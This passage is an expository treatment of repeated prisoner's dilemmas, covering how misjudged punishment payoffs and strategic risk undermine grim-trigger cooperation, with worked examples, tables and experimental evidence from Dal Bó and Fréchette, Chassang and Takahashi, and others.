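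The standing example shows why patience matters. Suppose A and B know that the payoff from mutual defection is either 0 or 0.4, and are certain of the other payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 1 in both cases, so if they can learn only from payoffs, they have to defect together to find out which it is. They can agree on a trial round in advance, so that neither treats it as a breach. If the payoff from mutual defection is 0, each of them loses 1 in the trial. At δ = 0.6 that is 40% of the 2.5 that permanent cooperation is worth, and at δ = 0.99 it is only 1%. If the payoffs are so noisy that they need ten trial rounds, the loss at δ = 0.99 rises to about 10%. It becomes negligible only as δ approaches 1.

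Patience also lets A and B learn what mutual defection pays without putting cooperation at risk. When δ is at least 0.625, they can cooperate whether it pays 0 or 0.4. When δ is 0.6, they can cooperate only if it pays 0. Suppose they are already cooperating at 0.6 and try mutual defection for one round. If it pays 0, they go back to cooperating and get 1.5 in total. If it pays 0.4, they never cooperate again and get 1. In either case, they would have got 2.5 by continuing to cooperate without the trial.

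A and B can learn what the punishment pays from an agreed trial, but B's willingness to defect in a trial is not direct evidence that he would punish a real breach. A still has to infer from B's payoffs whether he would, however patient the players are.

In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) study players who see only public signals of what the others did, such as the output of a joint project, and who may also not know how likely each signal is after each action. Fudenberg and Yamamoto look for strategies that form an equilibrium whichever version of the game is real, so that no player's best reply depends on his beliefs about which version it is. Very patient players can get close to any target payoffs above their minimax values if the signals are informative enough. Roughly, the signals must reveal which version is real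 even if one player deviates, and must let the players tell one player's deviation from another's.

One example uses the same payoffs as the standing prisoner's dilemma, but the game has two versions, and the action that counts as cooperating in one counts as defecting in the other. After one round, everyone sees which version is real, whatever they played. Players therefore risk at most one bad round, and nobody has to try out a punishment to find out.

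In another example, even very patient players can't reach full cooperation with strategies of this kind. Two partners work on a project without knowing how much the second partner's effort improves the results. If his effort does little, the results when he works hard look the same as those of a more productive partner who sometimes slacks off. Deterring a productive partner from slacking requires punishing poor results, which also punishes a less productive one for honest work.

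### Learning from other people's games

Players lose a lot by trying out a punishment, so they may prefer to look at what happened to others. In *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2023), Jehiel and Samuelson imagine players who consult a record of past games between other people. No record is long enough to show what people do after every possible history, so the players sort histories into two "analogy classes", clean if nobody has defected and dirty if somebody has. They work out how often people cooperated after clean histories (p) and after dirty ones (q), and assume their own partner will behave the same way.

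The record mixes games that are likely to last, in which players may cooperate, with games that are likely to end so soon that everyone defects from the start. Players know which kind they are playing, but they can't tell which kind a recorded game was. The short games therefore give players evidence about what follows a defection, even if nobody in a long game has ever defected.

With the standing payoffs, an equilibrium with at least some cooperation exists exactly when

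δp(p − q) ≥ 1/2,

where δ is the chance that a long game continues after each round. If p = 1 and q = 0, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. The short games make it harder to meet, because the defections in their opening rounds lower p. Suppose players see each other's actions perfectly, so that q = 0, and short games almost always end after one round. At δ = 0.6, p must then be at least 0.91, which means that about 81% of the games in the record must be long ones. But there must be some short games, since otherwise the record would contain no dirty histories and players would have nothing from which to estimate q. Universal defection is always an equilibrium too.

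Jehiel and Samuelson also show that players can cooperate for a while because they expect a punishment that doesn't exist. Suppose players learn nothing about each other's moves during the game. B can't respond to a defection he can't detect, so A could defect without consequences. But the record, compiled later, lists everyone's moves, and in it people defect more after a defection. A infers from this that his own defection would make B defect. With the standing payoffs, δ = 0.9 and 95% long games, their condition allows an equilibrium in which both players cooperate for thirteen rounds and then defect. A player who understood why defections follow each other in the record would defect immediately.

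In that model, the two groups of histories are fixed. In *Machine-Learning to Trust*, Spiegler (2025) lets the grouping depend on how useful it is for prediction, as in many machine-learning methods. He considers an endless line of players, each of whom decides whether to trust the next. A player loses θ, a number between 0 and 1, if he trusts, and gains 1 if his successor trusts. Each player sees only whether his predecessor trusted. For trust to continue, a successor must be more likely to trust after trust than after a refusal, and in equilibrium the difference must be exactly θ. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, everyone can trust all the time, because the threat of less trust after a refusal is enough to deter refusals.

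Spiegler's players predict their successors' behaviour with a model that sorts situations into groups and uses the average behaviour in each group. They choose the grouping that minimises the average squared prediction error plus a charge c for each group. If the model puts "predecessor trusted" and "predecessor refused" in the same group, a player believes that his choice won't affect his successor, so he refuses. When θ is the same in every game, the model keeps the two situations apart only if

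(share of trust) × (share of refusals) × θ² ≥ c.

The product of the two shares is at most 1/4, so trust can survive exactly when c ≤ θ²/4. With θ = 0.5, the charge c can be at most 0.0625. Even then, trust can't be universal. If c = 0.04, players can trust at most 80% of the time. With fewer refusals, the model would no longer have a separate category for them, and players would lose their reason to trust. Trust is also harder to sustain when players give up little by trusting, because a small θ makes behaviour in the two situations almost identical.

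Trust is even harder to sustain when its cost varies from game to game. Spiegler shows that, except at coincidental cost values, trust can't survive at m different cost levels if 2cm³ is greater than 1. With c = 0.04, it can survive at no more than two levels, however many there are. Players can trust all the time at some cost levels, but no more than half. At those levels nobody ever refuses, so the model has to predict the response to a refusal from situations at other cost levels, where trust sometimes breaks down.

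## How a misjudged punishment ends cooperation

A and B can be somewhat wrong about the payoff from mutual defection without behaving any differently. To find how large the error can be, we can set that payoff to p per round for each of them instead of 0. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma as long as p lies between −c and 1.

A player who cooperates forever gets 1/(1 − δ), as before. A player who defects gets b once and p in every later round, which comes to b + δp/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

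1/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δp/(1 − δ).

Since 1/(1 − δ) equals 1 + δ/(1 − δ), we can rearrange this to

δ(1 − p)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − 1.

The left-hand side is still the loss from punishment and the right-hand side the gain from deviating, but the deviator now loses 1 − p instead of 1 in each round of punishment.

### How much error cooperation can absorb

In the standing game, where b = 2, δ = 0.6 and p = 0, the loss is 1.5 and the gain is 1, so the slack is 0.5. The table shows how far each number can move while the other two stay fixed. The last column shows how much slack A and B lose if the number is 0.1 worse than they think.

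| | Standing value | Cooperation holds if it is | Slack lost for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from mutual defection (p)** | 0 | at most 1/3 | 0.15 |
| **Payoff from defecting alone (b)** | 2 | at most 2.5 | 0.10 |
| **Discount factor (δ)** | 0.6 | at least 0.5 | 0.50 |

A deviator receives b in only one round but p in every round of punishment, so at δ = 0.6 an error in p has one and a half times the effect of an equal error in b. These limits apply only if the other numbers are right. If p is really 0.2 and b is really 2.3, the loss is 1.2 and the gain is 1.3, so cooperation fails even though it could have survived either error alone.

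Patient players have more room for error. At δ = 0.9 an error in p is multiplied by nine, but the slack is 8, so cooperation holds for any p up to about 0.89. At δ = 0.51 it fails once p exceeds 0.04.

Experimenters often rescale the payoffs so that p no longer appears separately. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. To compare the games, they subtracted the mutual-defection payoff from every payoff and divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The gain from defecting then becomes g = (b − 1)/(1 − p), and cooperation requires a discount factor of at least g/(1 + g). When p rises from 0 to 0.4, the temptation b − 1 stays the same but players have less to lose, so g rises from 1 to 1.67, which gives the threshold of 0.625 from the previous section.

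The participants' behaviour depended on this threshold, especially once they had some experience. In their first repeated game, 34% cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was too low to support cooperation, and 51% did when it was high enough. By their seventh game, the figures were 14% and 49%. Above the threshold, each extra 0.1 of discount factor went with roughly 7 percentage points more cooperation in the seventh game and 10 in the fifteenth. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses the same distance from the threshold, in different notation. In the standing game, this distance is 0.1 if p is 0 and −0.025 if p is 0.4.

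These participants knew the payoffs, so the data show how people respond to more or less slack, but not how they cope with a wrong estimate. Positive slack also does not guarantee cooperation, since about half of the experienced players defected even when cooperation was an equilibrium.

The size of p also matters in games with a known end, if one accepts a different notion of equilibrium. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes one under which cooperation doesn't unravel from the last round. With payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection (p) and 0 for cooperating alone, grim trigger is an equilibrium in this sense in any game of at least three rounds. If p is 2 instead, the game must have at least five rounds.

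### Two failures

Someone, here called the designer, has to judge in advance whether a punishment is sufficient. The designer might be B himself or a lawyer who drafts the agreement between A and B. The designer can misjudge p, or can judge it correctly while A misjudges it. The figures from here on are illustrations that use invented payoffs and error sizes.

Suppose first that the designer assumes p is 0, but it is really 0.4 and only A knows it. This is the case from the previous section, in which A defected.

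Now suppose p really is 0, but A believes it is 0.4. He again expects 2.6 from defecting and 2.5 from cooperating, so he defects. He gets 2 in the first round and B gets −1, and neither gets anything afterwards.

| | Designer wrong (p is 0.4) | A wrong (p is 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **A expects from defecting** | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| **A gets** | 2.6 | 2 |
| **B gets** | −0.4 | −1 |
| **Pair gets, instead of 5** | 2.2 | 1 |
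| **Pair loses** | 2.8 | 4 |

In both cases A defects for an expected gain of 0.1, and the pair loses more than half the value of cooperation. When the mistake is A's, he loses 0.5 and B loses 3.5, so A has much less reason to check his estimate than B would like.

The loss also doesn't shrink when the error is only just over the limit. If the designer assumes p is 0 and it is actually 0.33, A cooperates and nobody loses anything. If p is actually 0.34, A defects and the pair's total drops from 5 to about 2.

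Most of the damage comes after the first round. When A wrongly believes that p is 0.4, his defection lowers the pair's total payoff by 1 in that round, and the permanent punishment lowers it by another 3. A discovers his error in the second round, but under grim trigger the pair can't return to cooperation. If instead the designer is wrong and p really is 0.4, returning to cooperation wouldn't help, because even grim trigger is too mild to deter defection.

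This permanence counts against grim trigger in evolutionary models as well. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, study populations of patient players who occasionally make mistakes, where strategies that earn more become more common. They identify a large class of strategies that can take over from a wide range of starting populations, whatever finite set of other strategies is present. None of these strategies is unforgiving. The players' mistakes are slips in play rather than wrong payoff estimates, but grim trigger ends cooperation after a single defection, whatever caused it.

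### When every player makes his own estimate

In both failures, one player was wrong by an amount chosen in advance. Suppose instead that every player estimates p before the first round and never revises the estimate. The true value of p is 0, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two thirds of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Everyone knows b and δ exactly and expects the others to follow grim trigger.

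A player then defects if his estimate is above 1/3, which is 1.67 standard deviations too high. About 4.8% of players overestimate by at least that much. If the errors are independent, at least one player defects in about 9% of pairs and 39% of groups of ten.

The figure for groups assumes that one defection ends cooperation for everyone and that the threshold is still 1/3. The second assumption is probably generous, because in Ray's example of firms that undercut each other, ten firms need much more patience than two. A given discount factor therefore leaves them less slack.

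The players are at risk even though their estimates are right on average, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A player who estimates p at −0.3 cooperates just like one who estimates it at 0. Whether a group keeps cooperating depends on its highest estimate, which averages about 0.31 among ten players, just below the limit. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 5%, the players would have to cut the standard deviation of their errors from 0.2 to about 0.13.

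*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar effect among people who want only the common good. Each of them can take some step that would significantly affect the others. If each acts on his own judgement of whether the step is a good idea, somebody takes it more often than would be best. A and B defect for a different reason, self-interest, but in both cases whoever has the most extreme estimate decides for everyone.

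These results also depend heavily on the assumptions that players' errors are independent and that each player makes only one estimate. If all ten players take their estimate from the same consultant, they make the same error, and only 4.8% of groups fail, but in those groups everybody defects at once. If players in a pair made a fresh estimate each round, with independent errors, cooperation would break down in about half of the pairs within seven rounds. The calculation also leaves out players who defect because they fear that another player's estimate will lead that player to defect. Including them could only increase the number of failures.

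### Making the punishment harsher

A natural remedy is to make the punishment worse, so that even a badly mistaken player would expect to lose by defecting. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, A and B have no punishment worse than grim trigger, so they would have to change the payoffs. Two partners in a joint venture, for example, could each give up their other customers, so that falling out would hurt both more. If this lowers p to −0.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the threat remains credible, because a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −1, which is worse.

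A player now defects only if he overestimates p by more than 0.83. If the standard deviation is still 0.2, about one player in 65,000 makes an error that large. But the punishment does more harm when it is used. A player who wrongly believes that p is 0.4 now gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by defecting, and his partner gets −1.75. The pair loses 5.5 in all, compared with 4 before.

The standard deviation may rise above 0.2. A and B may have some idea of what ordinary competition between them would be like, perhaps from before they began to cooperate, but they have never competed without their other customers. If the standard deviation rises to 0.5, an error of 0.83 is again 1.67 standard deviations, and 4.8% of players defect, as before.

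Old evidence can also become a poor guide because the players themselves have changed the situation. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that putting AI systems into use changes the environment, so past data no longer describe it. They make a general argument and don't measure errors about punishments. But if software now sets prices at both stations, an owner could go wrong in the same way by estimating the cost of a price war from one years ago, when both stations set their prices by hand.

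We can compare punishments by multiplying the probability that each is used by the payoff lost when it is used. The next table does this, counting only A's errors and assuming that B knows the true p. It also includes a milder punishment, in which the players defect for three rounds and then return to cooperation.

| Payoff during punishment | Duration | Standard deviation of A's error | Chance that A defects | Pair's loss if he does | Expected loss |
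|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | three rounds | 0.2 | 23% | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| 0 | permanent | 0.2 | 4.8% | 4 | 0.19 |
| −0.2 | permanent | 0.2 | 0.4% | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | permanent | 0.2 | 0.0015% | 5.5 | under 0.001 |
| −0.5 | permanent | 0.3 | 0.3% | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | permanent | 0.5 | 4.8% | 5.5 | 0.26 |

Each use of the three-round punishment lowers payoffs less than grim trigger does, because A learns that mutual defection yields nothing and cooperates afterwards. But it lowers a deviator's payoff by only 1.18, which leaves so little margin for error that A defects if he estimates p at more than 0.15. The pair uses it almost five times as often as grim trigger, and the total loss is four times as large.

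Lowering p to −0.5 backfires only if the standard deviation rises above about 0.46, more than double its original value. With the lower p, each round of punishment reduces a deviator's payoff by 1.5 instead of 1. If errors grew in proportion to that loss, the standard deviation would be 0.3, and the harsher punishment would still be far better than the original. On these numbers, the harsher punishment is a mistake only when the players understand it much less well than the milder one.

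If A can also defect by accident, too severe a punishment can increase the expected loss, because severity makes accidents more harmful without making them rarer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A defects by accident, and the standard deviation is 0.2. The expected loss is then about 0.39 when p is 0, 0.25 when p is −0.2 and 0.28 when p is −0.5. Lowering p from 0 to −0.2 removes most of the defections that severity can prevent, and lowering it further mainly increases the loss from those it can't. Severity also makes false triggers, where the punishment starts although nobody deviated, more harmful without making them rarer.

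Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, finds that larger penalties have diminishing returns in a different model. Players meet at random, and each either plays tit for tat or always defects. A penalty reduces the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. With his example payoffs and no penalty, tit for tat spreads only if at least a third of the population already uses it. A penalty that halves the payoff from defecting lowers this share to 20%, and one that removes the payoff entirely lowers it only to 14%. The required share never reaches zero, however large the penalty, because the penalty applies only when a defector meets a cooperator and so doesn't protect a lone cooperator among defectors.

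### Doubts about the punisher and disputes about the breach

Misjudging p is an error about how much the punishment would hurt, but other mistakes also start punishments. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) defines a norm in a way that helps to tell these mistakes apart. A norm specifies how the players should behave, how each judges whether the other has deviated, and what punishment follows. A player can estimate p correctly and still be wrong about whether the other will carry out the punishment, or the two can disagree about what they agreed to.

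Suppose A knows that p is 0 but thinks B will punish a defection only with probability q, and will otherwise overlook it and keep cooperating. If A plans to defect just once, his expected loss is 1.5q and his gain is 1, so he cooperates only if q is at least 2/3. A punishment with a p of 0 that he expects with probability 2/3 deters him exactly as well as a certain punishment with a p of 1/3.

Someone who sees only that A defected can't tell which of the two he doubted, but the right remedy depends on it. When p is −0.5, A cooperates even if he puts q as low as 0.44, so a harsher punishment seems to help here as well. But it also gives B a stronger reason to accept an apology. When the punishment is due to start, B would gain 2.5 from renewed cooperation if p is 0 and 3.75 if p is −0.5. If A accounts for this, his estimate of q should fall, and the extra severity may achieve little. Making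 B's threat more believable, for instance by rewarding him for carrying it out, addresses the doubt directly.

A disagreement about what counts as a breach can lead to punishment even if both players estimate every payoff correctly. Stastny and colleagues built a game in which a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect two types of coin. They can collect a "Cooperation" coin only by stepping onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement" coin. They earn the highest total by collecting only Cooperation coins, but one of them then benefits more than the other. If they also care about equality, the player who benefits less should be free to take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

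Suppose one player thinks cooperation means getting the highest total reward, and the other thinks it means splitting the rewards more equally. When the second player takes a Disagreement coin, he believes he is keeping the agreement, but the first believes he has broken it. The algorithm that Stastny and colleagues use to enforce such agreements already requires each player to know the other's rewards in full, so a better estimate of the punishment wouldn't resolve this conflict. A harsher punishment also wouldn't deter a player who doesn't think he is doing anything to deserve it.

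## How small doubts about payoffs make cooperation unsafe

A player who judges the punishment correctly may still defect if he fears that the other player has misjudged it. This danger, that another player will act on a different estimate of the payoffs, is called strategic risk. It can end cooperation even when both players know the payoffs almost exactly.

### Two reasons to defect

Suppose A and B follow grim trigger in the standing game, with δ = 0.6. The table gives A's total payoff, including all later rounds, for each combination of choices in the current round.

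| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2.5 | −1 |
| **A defects** | 2 | 0 |

Chassang and Takahashi distinguish two motives for defecting. The predatory motive is the temptation to gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates. For A, this gain is b − 1 = 1 in the current round. The preemptive motive is the wish to avoid the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects, which for A is c = 1.

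If B cooperates, the threat of punishment outweighs A's predatory motive to defect by the slack of 0.5. The threat doesn't weaken A's preemptive motive, because if B defects, permanent mutual defection follows whatever A does.

If A thinks B will defect with probability r, cooperating gains him 0.5 with probability 1 − r and loses him 1 with probability r, so he cooperates only if r is at most 1/3. More patient players can tolerate a higher r, up to 0.57 at δ = 0.7 and 0.89 at δ = 0.9.

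Even when two players understand their situation, a small doubt about payoffs can grow into a one-in-three chance of defection.

### A chain of second guesses

Chassang and Takahashi change the game slightly. Each round starts with a random draw of a whole number from 1 to L, all equally likely. If the number is L, A gets a prize for defecting that is large enough (more than 5 in the standing game) that he defects whatever he expects B to do. Otherwise, the payoffs are the usual ones. B's payoffs never change.

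A sees the number. B sees either the number itself or the one just below it, with equal probability. If L is 1,000, A is tempted in one round out of 1,000 on average, and B's reading is never wrong by more than 1. Even so, grim trigger unravels at δ = 0.6:

1. If A sees 1,000, he takes the prize and defects.
2. If B sees 1,000, he knows that A has seen it too, so he defects to protect himself.
3. If B sees 999, the number is equally likely to be 999 or 1,000. The chance that A defects is at least 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 that B can tolerate, so B defects.
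4. If A sees 999, he knows that there is no prize. But there is a probability of 1/2 that B also saw 999 and will defect, so A defects.
5. If B sees 998, there is a probability of 1/2 that A saw 999 and will defect, so B defects.

The same reasoning applies to 998 for A, 997 for B, and so on down to the lowest number. When the number is 500, both players know that the payoffs are normal, and each knows that the other knows it, but they still defect. Raising L to a million makes the temptation rarer and the chain of reasoning longer but doesn't weaken any step.

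At δ = 0.7 the chain stops at the third step. Cooperation for ever is now worth 3.33, so if B sees 999 and expects A to defect only at 1,000, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3.33 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.17 to him on average, while defecting is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. B therefore cooperates, so A can safely cooperate when he sees 999, and neither player has a reason to defect at lower numbers.

The general condition for grim trigger to survive this change is

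δ/(1 − δ) > b − 1 + c.

The discounted loss from punishment must exceed the sum of the two motives, not just the predatory one, so the slack must be larger than c. In the standing game the loss is 1.5. Cooperation passes the ordinary test, which requires a loss above 1, but fails this one, which requires a loss above 2. The stricter test raises the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 2/3. At δ = 0.7 the loss is 2.33, which is enough.

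Cooperating has to be risk-dominant, which here means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Chassang and Takahashi prove that this condition applies beyond their numerical example. If grim trigger satisfies it, grim trigger survives every sufficiently small change of this general kind. They also extend the one-shot deviation principle, so that one can test a strategy's robustness one round at a time, with the value of the future added to each payoff.

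### What counts as a small doubt

A strategy that fails the test is vulnerable to some arbitrarily small doubts, but not to all of them. The chain depends on small differences between what the players see. If B saw the number as accurately as A does, both would defect at 1,000 and could safely cooperate at every other number.

A strategy that passes is safe against small enough doubts, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold. Chassang and Takahashi allow the payoffs to differ slightly from the standard ones most of the time, or by a lot on rare occasions. The players' errors in the previous section were larger, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a pair at δ = 0.7 would survive them.

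Those players also kept the same private estimate throughout the relationship, whereas in the basic model a new random change affects the payoffs each round. Chassang and Takahashi extend their results to lasting changes, provided that players' private knowledge of these changes soon becomes public. If the knowledge stays private, players can build reputations, and then even permanent defection may no longer be an equilibrium.

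### Punishing only the defector

Grim trigger does nothing to compensate a player who cooperates while his partner defects. Chassang and Takahashi compare it with selective punishment, which we met earlier as an answer to the problem of renegotiation. Their version has four modes:

- **Cooperation:** both players cooperate.
- **Punishment of A:** A cooperates and B defects.
- **Punishment of B:** B cooperates and A defects.
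- **Mutual defection:** both players defect.

If one player departs from what the current mode prescribes, his punishment starts, or restarts if it was already under way. If both depart in the same round, they move to mutual defection. If both follow the prescribed actions during a round of punishment, the punishment continues into the next round with probability ρ, and they return to cooperation with probability 1 − ρ.

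Take δ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, and let v be the total payoff of a player whose punishment is about to start. He gets −1 in the first round. After that the punishment continues with probability 0.3, or cooperation worth 2.5 resumes with probability 0.7. So

v = −1 + 0.6 × (0.3v + 0.7 × 2.5),

which gives v = 0.06. The player he wronged gets 2 instead of −1 in each round of punishment, for a total of 3.72. The next table shows A's total payoffs under both strategies, in a round where the plan calls for cooperation.

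| | Grim trigger, B cooperates | Grim trigger, B defects | Selective, B cooperates | Selective, B defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.23 |
| **A defects** | 2 | 0 | 2.04 | 0 |

Under selective punishment, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so in the game with the numbers, neither has to guess what the other has seen. The chain now breaks at the second step, because even if B sees 1,000 and knows that A is about to defect, he prefers to cooperate, lose 1 now and collect his compensation afterwards.

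A suitable ρ exists whenever δ/(1 − δ) is larger than both b − 1 and c. Grim trigger requires δ/(1 − δ) to be larger than the sum of b − 1 and c. In the standing game, selective punishment therefore works at any δ above 1/2, so requiring robustness barely increases how patient the players must be.

The punished player must also be willing to go through with his punishment, and with these numbers he barely is. He gets 0.061 by cooperating as the plan requires. If he defects, he gets 0 in that round and the punishment restarts, which is worth 0.037 today, so the margin is only 0.024. If he really lost slightly more than 1.05 by cooperating alone, instead of 1, he would refuse. A punishment that always ends after one round (ρ = 0) would raise this margin to 0.2 but lower the slack in the cooperative mode from 0.46 to 0.2. The strategy is robust in the theorem's sense in both cases, but an error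 of about 5% in c, the loss from cooperating alone, could make the first version fail.

When c is too large, cooperation can't survive small doubts about payoffs. Suppose c is 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. Grim trigger still passes the ordinary test by 1.5 to 1. But a player who cooperated alone would lose 3, and the best future the other player could credibly offer him in return is worth less than 1.9 today, so he would never agree to it. Chassang and Takahashi show that in any game where players can't be induced to cooperate alone, even for a single round, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives small doubts.

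### When harsher consequences increase the fear

Because the ordinary test leaves out c, it can be misleading about which changes make cooperation safer. Chassang and Takahashi consider two firms that become more dependent on each other in a joint venture. b falls because a firm gains less by pulling out, but c rises because the firm left behind suffers more. The rise in c may be larger than the fall in b, since the firm that leaves first has had time to prepare.

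Suppose δ is 0.7, and the partners' greater dependence on each other lowers b from 2 to 1.6 and raises c from 1 to 1.8. The slack grows from 1.33 to 1.73, so the venture is more stable by the ordinary test. But c was smaller than the slack before and is now larger, so the greater dependence has made cooperation unsafe.

The harsher punishment from the previous section can make cooperation safe or leave it unsafe. There, two partners lowered the payoff from mutual defection to −0.5 by giving up their other customers. At δ = 0.6, this raises the slack from 0.5 to 1.25. If a lone cooperator still gets −1, he is only 0.5 worse off than under mutual defection, so the preemptive motive shrinks and cooperation becomes safe. If his payoff falls to −2, the difference is 1.5, and cooperation remains unsafe despite the larger slack.

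*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies the same reasoning to armed groups. In each round, two groups decide at the same time whether to keep the peace or attack. If both keep the peace, each receives π and the game continues. If either attacks, war begins and the game ends with fixed payoffs: F for a group that attacks a peaceful neighbour, S for the group it attacks, and W for each if both attack, where F > W > S. We can model grim trigger the same way, with permanent mutual defection as the war.

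If the groups know all the payoffs, they can keep the peace as long as π/(1 − δ) is at least F, so that neither gains by attacking. The payoffs W and S don't matter, because no group expects an attack.

To introduce strategic risk, Chassang and Padro i Miquel let the benefit of peace vary from round to round. Each group sees the current benefit with a small private error and learns the exact figure afterwards. Very occasionally peace is worth so little that a group would attack in any case, which plays the same role as the number 1,000 in the earlier example. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each group keeps the peace only when its reading is above a cutoff. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then shrink the errors towards zero, and after that the variation itself. For two equally armed groups, peace survives if

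π/(1 − δ) − F > W − S.

The left-hand side is the slack, and the right-hand side is how much a group gains by attacking a neighbour who is also attacking.

More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, so F, W and S all fall. When payoffs are known, only the fall in F matters, so additional weapons always deter. Under strategic risk, additional weapons make peace less safe if S falls by more than the combined fall in F and W. The following figures are invented and assume that peace is worth 2.5 to each group.

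| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Slack | W − S | Is peace safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Moderate | 1.5 | −1 | −3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Very many | −10 | −10.2 | −10.5 | 12.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

In the middle row, an attack is less tempting than before, but being caught unprepared is much more dangerous. In the last row, war destroys both sides whoever starts it, so a group gains little by striking first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the peace between the superpowers while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their argument is theoretical, and those conflicts differ in many other ways.

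They find a similar reversal for groups of unequal strength. With known payoffs, inequality makes peace harder to keep, because the stronger group has more to gain from attacking. Under strategic risk, inequality can make peace easier to keep, because peace is safe only if the product of the two groups' slacks exceeds the product of their gains from preemption. Two equal groups, each with a slack of 0.5 and a preemptive gain of 1, fail this test because 0.25 is less than 1. If one group becomes much stronger, its slack might fall to 0.2 and the weaker group's rise to 1. The preemptive gain might fall to 0.3 for both, since the strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weak one achieves little by launching one. Peace is then safe, because the product of the slacks is 0.2 and the product of the gains is 0.09. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to keep the stronger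 group's slack above zero.

A shorter punishment can be better when its worst effects fall on the player who was wronged. Outside intervention that stops a war after a delay is an example. When payoffs are known, it weakens deterrence, because the attacker expects a shorter punishment. But it also shortens the suffering of a group caught by surprise. Suppose the peacekeepers' settlement would give each group 0.5 a round. In the round before they arrive, an attacker gets 0.2, a victim gets −1, and groups that attacked simultaneously get 0 each. The preemptive gain, from having attacked simultaneously instead of being the victim, is therefore 1. Adding the attacker's 0.2 gives 1.2, which is more than 0.5, so arriving a round earlier makes peace safer. If the victim has recovered by then and also gets 0, the sum is only 0.2, and arriving earlier makes peace less safe.

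### The lone cooperator's loss in the laboratory

If players think only about the predatory motive, c should have no effect on how often they cooperate. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter threshold for δ from axioms about how players choose among equilibria, and found in an experiment that it predicted cooperation well. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the threshold based on risk dominance is (b − 1 + c)/(b + c), which is 2/3 in the standing game, the same as in Chassang and Takahashi's condition.

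Several games in the survey's data have the standing game's temptation, b = 2, and a continuation probability of 0.75. They all have a discounted loss from punishment of 3 and differ only in c. The last column shows how many participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game.

| c | Ordinary test | Test with strategic risk | Participants | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
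| 0.25 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 1.25 | 56 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 1.5 | 114 | 54% |
| 1 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 2 | 42 | 40% |
| 8 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 9 | 20 | 0% |

Different teams ran these experiments, and the last row comes from a single session by Blonski and colleagues, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. But the pattern also appears in the full data set. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising c by 1 lowered first-round cooperation by about 6 percentage points in participants' first game, 8 in the seventh and 14 in the fifteenth. The last figure is imprecise, but it is close to the estimated 16-point effect of raising b by 1, and the condition for risk dominance gives the two payoffs equal weight.

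In the seventh game, 16% of participants cooperated when cooperation was not risk-dominant, and 56% did when it was, so 44% still defected even when the stricter test was met. Cooperation rates also differed between games that failed the test. In two games with a continuation probability of 0.75, b − 1 and c added up to 4. Cooperation was 32% when both were 2, but 5% when b − 1 was 0.5 and c was 3.5, which suggests that some people fear being exploited more than the formula allows. When Blonski and colleagues raised the continuation probability to 0.875 in the second game, cooperation became risk-dominant and rose from 5% to 30%.

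Dal Bó and Fréchette use a more gradual measure: how confident a player must be that his partner will follow grim trigger, rather than always defect, for cooperating to be worthwhile. In the standing game, this threshold is 67% at δ = 0.6 and 43% at δ = 0.7. Among games in which cooperation was risk-dominant, cooperation by the fifteenth game was about 11 percentage points lower for each 10-point increase in the threshold. They conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is very robust to uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

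These participants knew the payoffs and had no reason to suspect that a partner had misread them. The experiments support the idea that people weigh the preemptive motive, but they do not test whether small errors about payoffs set off the chain of second guesses. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) links the two in theory. It shows that when δ is above Blonski and colleagues' threshold, one equilibrium that survives small changes in the players' payoffs is for players to cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random after any other outcome.

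Players who communicate before choosing their strategies may need a different threshold, and Andres (2024) proposes one in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*.

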